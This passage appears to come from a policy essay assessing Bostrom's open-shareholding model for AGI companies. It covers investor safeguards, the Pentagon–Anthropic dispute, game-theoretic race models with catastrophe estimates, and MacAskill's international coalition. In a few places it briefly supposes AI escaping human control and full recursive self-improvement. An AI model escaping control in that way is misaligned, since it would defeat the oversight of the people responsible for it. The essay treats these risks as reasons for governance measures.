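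### Safeguards and their cost in security

Bostrom suggests several ways to reassure investors. The least restrictive is a public pledge, which would hardly weaken the host's security because the host could break it in an emergency, but investors know that. Congress could put the promise into a statute, but a later Congress could repeal it. Breaking a treaty would be more embarrassing and might provoke retaliation, but a treaty would also make it harder for the host to act against a shareholder country that turned hostile.

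AGI Corp could borrow legal devices from multinationals, such as having a foreign company hold some of its intellectual property. If the United States broke its word, other governments could also seize the data centers on their territory, which would hurt the US government. Keeping model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) abroad would deter it less, since a copy in Switzerland doesn't stop officials from taking the copy in Virginia. Spreading weights and data centers across countries also creates considerable risks for the host, because spies have more places to steal the weights from and each country with a large data center could seize the AGI hardware there.

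Politically connected shareholders are another safeguard. Bostrom notes that multinationals sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors for this purpose. The drawback for security is that some of the officials who decide whether to restrict the company would lose money if they did.

American shareholders have more reason to protect the company than to protect its foreign owners. If foreigners own 40% of a company worth $1 trillion and Congress makes them sell to Americans at half price, the American buyers gain $200 billion. A senator who owns shares might therefore oppose nationalization but vote for the forced sale.

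The most drastic safeguard is a remote off switch for the data centers. Each of *M* countries would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages. The machines would run as long as at least *N* messages arrived, so shutting them down would require *M* − *N* + 1 countries to stop sending. For example, with nine countries and four messages needed, at least six countries would have to stop, leaving only three messages.

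Much depends on which nine countries hold the keys. If four of them would support the United States in any dispute, their signals are enough to keep the machines running, and the other five cannot stop them. If only three would, the other six can stop the machines, but only if all six agree to do so.

This shutdown switch would weaken the host's security more than any other safeguard, and the United States has the most reason to refuse the safeguards that would constrain it most. Six foreign governments could shut down American AI during a war, or over a trade dispute unrelated to shareholders. An enemy that jammed the signals could do so alone. Foreign investors couldn't fully rely on the switch either, since the data centers would be on American soil and engineers might find a way to remove it.

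### Russia's reserves, TikTok and government stakes

The freezing of Russian reserves gives some evidence of how governments under pressure treat foreign owners. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Most of the money was in Europe, where governments argued for years about whether they could confiscate it. In December 2025, the EU made its freeze indefinite but chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of using the Russian assets. Governments were evidently reluctant to take ownership, but a freeze would be enough to make AGI shares useless to a rival during a conflict.

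TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, had to sell control of the app's valuable American business. Congress passed a law in April 2024 that banned TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold its operations there, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. The deal closed a year later. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new company, while Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX took 15% each. ByteDance's influential American shareholders failed to stop Congress from passing the law.

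The TikTok case is fairly close to what an OGI investor would fear, since Bostrom counts forced sales as expropriation. The TikTok law also treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary once investors from that country own 20% of it. AGI Corp would meet that threshold if Chinese investors held a stake at the 20% limit in Bostrom's example.

The US government has also acquired shares in companies. In June 2025, it took a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share gave it a veto over matters such as moving production abroad. In August, it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already awarded. Intel's board agreed to the deal two weeks after President Donald Trump demanded the chief executive's resignation. Both deals suggest that a host government can use its bargaining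 power to gain considerable influence over a company, without a seizure that would test the Fifth Amendment.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the closest test so far, because it concerned military access to a leading AI company's models. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company on February 24 and gave it three days to drop both limits. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits.

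The reach of the Defense Production Act was unclear. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that it depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities helped both sides.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The government targeted the company's customers rather than taking shares. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says this cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

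Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. On August 27, in a case that dealt with only one of them, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it due process under the Fifth Amendment. A week later, a senior Pentagon official said that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

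The appeals court had already refused to suspend that designation in April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

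Investors can take some comfort from this record, since a judge ruled against the President in a national security case. But the ruling took six months, which could be too long in a fast takeoff, and it was based more on free speech and fair procedure than on the value of shares. The April decision suggests that judges will give shareholders' losses less weight than the military's stated need for the technology.

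The dispute also makes the off switch look unrealistic, because a government that rejects two contractual limits from an American company is unlikely to let foreign states turn off its data centers. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. The appeals court took seriously the fear of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

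Investors kept buying despite the dispute. Bloomberg Government put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February, when the dispute broke out, and the company was worth more than four times as much after its first day of trading in November. Buyers had been warned about the regulatory risk. In June, when Anthropic was fighting a new export control, an analyst told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's own filing lists the Pentagon among the dangers to its business.

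When a reader doubted American promises, Bostrom replied that foreigners still wanted US assets and that yields on 30-year US government bonds were not high by historical standards. He argued that if trust in American property law holds while trust in other American commitments falls, that is a reason to build on property law. The share price supports his argument for ordinary investors, although fast growth can outweigh a lot of political risk. The large state investors known to hold Anthropic stock, GIC and MGX, come from countries friendly to the United States, and no rival country has yet relied on American AI shares for its security.

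### Could China be the host?

Bostrom describes OGI as geographically neutral, meaning that any technologically capable country could be the host. A LessWrong reader objected that the model's appeal depends on well-established property rights, which China lacks. The reader considered China the second most likely home of a leading AGI company, and expected that arbitrary enforcement of corporate law, boards with little independence and interference by the Communist Party would leave foreign investors there without credible protection.

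Bostrom replied that foreign investors in a Chinese version of OGI would, by definition, have reasonably reliable assurances. The reader's points therefore affect how likely that version is, not how desirable it would be. He said that such a version would still seem better than a Chinese company without those assurances or a Chinese Manhattan Project, but that he understands the Chinese context less well than the American one.

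The distinction is correct, but it undermines one of Bostrom's main arguments. He recommends OGI largely because it is feasible and uses existing laws, whereas in China somebody would first have to create the protections. Supporters of a CERN for AGI could use the same defense, since a treaty that every government reliably kept would also be desirable. Yet Bostrom rates that model lower because he doubts that governments would agree to it.

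## Racing, and the comparison with government and international projects

Bostrom expects open shareholding to make an international race somewhat less dangerous. A government that owns part of the leading AGI company benefits if that company succeeds, so it has less reason to rush its own project. This is plausible, but a stake of the size he suggests would change a rival's decision only in a narrow range of cases.

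### How a stake could slow a rival

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

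A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". If *e* is 1, the team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't care which team wins. A team that would get a fifth of a rival's winnings, and cares only about its share of the winnings, has an enmity of 0.8.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to another team, so this raises its expected payoff by *seε*/*μ*. But the wins it would have had anyway become less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

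With two teams and *μ* = 1, full enmity leads to a 50% chance of disaster. Lowering enmity to 0.8 cuts this to 37.5%, and at 0.5 both teams choose full safety. However, these figures assume that each team has a stake in the other's success. Under OGI, China could buy part of an American company, but Americans might get no share of a Chinese state project.

The model also implies that stock market listings could increase the risk, because they make companies disclose more. With full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know one another's capabilities. Lowering enmity to 0.8 reduces it only to 59%, still above the 50% with no stakes and no information. A listing probably has a smaller effect in practice, because AI companies already release their models and publish test results.

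### When a 20% stake is too small

In that model, teams can adjust their safety in small steps, so even a small stake can help. A government might instead have to choose between a careful program and a hasty one. Suppose that care gives it a 40% chance of beating AGI Corp, and that either winner's AGI would be 90% safe. Haste raises its chance to 60%, but its own AGI would then be only 70% safe. If *v* is the value it puts on a safe win by AGI Corp, compared with 1 for its own, its expected payoffs are:

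- **Care:** 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9*v* = 0.36 + 0.54*v*
- **Haste:** 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9*v* = 0.42 + 0.36*v*

Care is better only if *v* is above one third. A government whose only interest in AGI Corp is a 20% stake gets 0.468 from care and 0.492 from haste, so it rushes, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 22%.

The stake could still change the government's decision if it expected other benefits from an American success, such as new medicines, and valued them at more than 13% of a win of its own. If it saw a 60% chance of losing its shares in a crisis, the stake would be worth only 8% of a win, and the other benefits would have to be worth more than 25%.

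Bostrom can imagine rivals stepping back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous, but in that case the shares might hardly matter. In this example, if a hasty win had less than a 60% chance of being safe, even a government that owned no shares would do better to proceed carefully. The 20% stake changes the decision only if that chance is between 60% and 66%.

Shares also don't protect a country's military position. The United States might refuse to export its best AI, and then shareholders couldn't use their dividends to buy it. Bostrom accepts that rivals may pursue their own AGI even if they own much of the American company and trust Washington to respect their shares. He writes that the participation now on offer is "certainly not enough" to make them stop, though it might reduce the urgency or scale of their efforts. A government that feared American coercion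 could value AGI Corp's success below zero. If it put the value at −0.2 before counting any shares, it would choose care only if it owned more than 53% of the company, well above the 20% limit Bostrom suggests for one country.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in a country's interest, partly because it makes rivals more likely to race. Persuading governments of this might do more to discourage racing than selling them shares, but it could be difficult. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

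### One company or several

Foreign shareholding does little about the separate problem of racing between American companies. Bostrom thinks the choice between one leading company (OGI-1) and several (OGI-N) depends on what the main danger is. If AGI is much like other technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices, but if it might escape human control, the leader may need to pause to test safeguards, which is hard with competitors close behind.

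Armstrong and colleagues give some support to having fewer companies. In their model, with full enmity, *μ* = 1 and no information about capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. If all teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.8 gives full safety.

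Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how competition affects the "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
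| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Each company in Gan's model gains from being early but counts only part of the danger its speed adds. It delays another month only if doing so reduces the cumulative hazard by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much arriving early helps a company win, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three companies, this threshold is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the industry accepts the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

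The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, not forecasts. Gan took them from a scenario and set *κ* so that three companies would race at that speed. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%. The model leaves out the benefits to customers, so it can't show whether waiting 69 months would be worthwhile. It also leaves out foreign competitors. By the same reasoning, a single American company would choose the slow pace because it would have no domestic rival to beat, but only if China were far enough behind.

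OGI-1 could also make foreign rivals more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Subsidizing AGI Corp until it has a commanding lead would leave every foreign competitor behind, though governments may not behave like participants in an experiment.

Open shareholding could in principle reduce racing under OGI-N. Bostrom notes that investors could protect themselves by buying shares in all plausible winners. Somebody who owned the same fraction of each company wouldn't care which one won, and would want all of them to avoid a catastrophe. If such investors controlled the companies, they would have good reason to slow the whole industry. At Anthropic and Meta, however, founders hold most of the votes, and each founder's fortune depends mainly on one company.

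### Pausing together, and antitrust law

Several companies could also agree to slow down, which would achieve much more than one company slowing down alone. In Gan's model, if one of three companies adopts the coordinated pace, the other two slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring.

On September 29, 2026, five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia entered into the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on the speed of AI development, and Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring thought might raise antitrust concerns.

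Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and the companies already face a 2026 lawsuit over slowing AI. Gan notes that American guidance on research ventures and standard-setting allows officials to weigh an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. Under that approach, an agreement on safety tests should be easier to defend than one on prices or output, but an agreement to delay products resembles a limit on output.

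Under OGI-1, the leading company could pause without anyone else's agreement. However, the antitrust waiver in Bostrom's example wouldn't by itself prevent private lawsuits over the company's takeovers of competitors, so the company might also need an exemption from Congress.

OGI-N could instead have a legal speed limit on AI development for every company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes one in his proposed principles for legislation, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI. A law would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, and companies wouldn't need to negotiate the pace among themselves. It would also be fully compatible with open shareholding, though investors might lobby against it.

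### Practical differences between the models

The four models differ most in who pays, how much governments must build from scratch, and what happens to the present AI companies:

| | OGI | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mainly private investors | One government | Many governments | Governments, as shareholders |
| What it needs first | Little beyond present law | A large state project | A treaty and a new laboratory | A treaty and a new organization |
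| Main security problem | Foreign data centers and public disclosures | Spies inside one project | Staff from many countries | Many member governments |
| Present AI companies | Keep running their projects | Lose control of AGI | Lose control of AGI | May get contracts |
| Stops other projects? | Only with further measures | Only with further measures | Only with further measures | Only with further measures |

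OGI's best-supported advantage is funding. Anthropic has made roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments without a vote in Congress. That is about as much as the United States spends on defense in a year, and a government project could probably raise it only in an emergency.

Bostrom is less convincing on speed. He says that treaties for an AGI project modeled on CERN or Intelsat would take longer to arrange than OGI, which is true of an agreement among nearly all countries. But eleven countries signed Intelsat's interim agreement in August 1964, and its first satellite was in orbit the following April. They postponed the permanent arrangements, which took effect only in 1973. A small group of countries could also start an AGI project under an interim agreement, although they would be giving up far more than Intelsat's members did.

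He also doubts that a CERN for AGI could keep secrets or match a company's pace. The concern about espionage is reasonable, since CERN's physicists want to publish their results and AGI researchers might need to hide theirs. But American AI companies also hire people from many countries, and OGI would place some data centers abroad. The original Manhattan Project leaked its bomb designs to the Soviet Union despite strict military security.

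None of the models would stop competing projects unless governments added a ban or some other restriction. Intelsat didn't prevent the Soviet Union from setting up a competitor, Intersputnik. Under OGI-1, the United States could choose to license only one company, press other countries to ban their own projects, and use its influence over chip supplies against those that refused. Bostrom says a Manhattan Project would have roughly the same options.

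Bostrom concedes several points to the international models. A CERN for AGI might be fairer than a Manhattan Project and more agreeable to the great powers. An Intelsat for AGI might seem more legitimate than a company based in someone else's country, and its members could more easily avoid American taxes on their profits. China might be willing to close its own projects in favor of a shared intergovernmental one, but not in favor of an American company. OGI could therefore be easier to start but worse at ending the race. Bostrom replies that China looks unlikely at present to close its projects in either case.

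Algon's comparison table for aisafety.info rates the same models on many of these points. It uses Bostrom's views where they were available and Algon's own judgment elsewhere, without marking which is which. The entries on government funding, openness to investors and the failure to preclude other projects follow Bostrom's paper closely. The following appear to be Algon's own:

- the setup times of "months" for OGI and "years" for the three alternatives
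- the ratings for adaptability and for the ability to enforce safety standards
- the "low" difficulty of protecting a Manhattan Project's secrets
- the rating of OGI-N as less likely than OGI-1 to concentrate power

Bostrom says that OGI discourages extreme concentrations of power equally well with one company or many, so the last rating differs from his paper. Algon's table also gives all governments a share in a CERN for AGI, whereas Bostrom allows that Western allies could run one by themselves.

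### MacAskill's coalition

The philosopher William MacAskill set out the case for an international project in a January 2026 research note for Forethought. He wants a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that its developers could slow down or pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. He thinks most of the benefit comes from achieving both.

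He models the project on Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking, to improve the chance that China would join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen.

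Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. In the draft treaty, a member needs approval and oversight for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, and must not give the resulting AI the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Non-member countries that respect the limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that break the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

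The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to later members, including companies and individuals. Only countries could vote. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and which values to build into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

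If private investors bought the whole 23%, the voting countries would hold 77% of the equity, and America's 52% would give it 67.5% of the votes, just enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. With nine founders, the second condition would still require the United States to get five others to agree, but MacAskill's draft treaty omits this condition. Under the draft, the main check on American power could disappear as the project sold shares.

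MacAskill expects the United States to join because joining would spread the costs, attract foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. He thinks such threats become more plausible if American leaders believe that an intelligence explosion is possible, but that they probably won't believe this. Bostrom's worry about feasibility therefore still applies, though less strongly than it would to a project run by the United Nations.

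MacAskill himself worries that such a project would be a very unusual form of government, that bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions, and that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He also describes the note as a work in progress and says its specifics are almost certainly somewhat wrong.

MacAskill's main argument is strongest against OGI-N, which keeps several companies in the race. OGI-1 could also provide the pause he wants. The better reason to prefer his coalition to OGI-1 is that it would give foreign governments formal power over the most important decisions, whereas shareholders can own much of a company and still have almost no say. The coalition would also limit the power of the United States, so Washington might refuse it. The two proposals overlap, since MacAskill would let private investors around the world buy non-voting shares.

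### Chips and investment between the United States and China

OGI fits existing American law best when the investors come from friendly countries. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and was still doing so at the end of 2026. In February 2025, President Trump directed officials to use CFIUS reviews to keep investors linked to China out of American technology and other strategic industries. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has also banned some American investments in Chinese AI and required investors to report others.

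Small purchases are easier because CFIUS generally doesn't review passive holdings of up to 10% in a listed company. Anthropic's stock market debut therefore gave some Chinese investors a way to share in its profits. But China restricts how much money its citizens can take abroad and what they can buy with it. Holdings this small also wouldn't reassure a government about its security.

A 20% stake, however, would cost China nearly $360 billion at Anthropic's first-day value. That is about a tenth of China's foreign currency reserves and more than the frozen Russian reserves, and it would buy into only one of several American contenders. Washington would first have to reverse its policy on Chinese investment, and even then China would have to put the money where the US could freeze it.

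Bostrom would let the United States keep its export controls under OGI. He suggests offering shares with extra votes to countries that help enforce them. That might work well with the Netherlands or Japan, which make chipmaking equipment, but it would make OGI less attractive to China. Owning shares in AGI Corp would give China a reason to welcome the company's success, but under the export controls China might never be allowed to use the technology.
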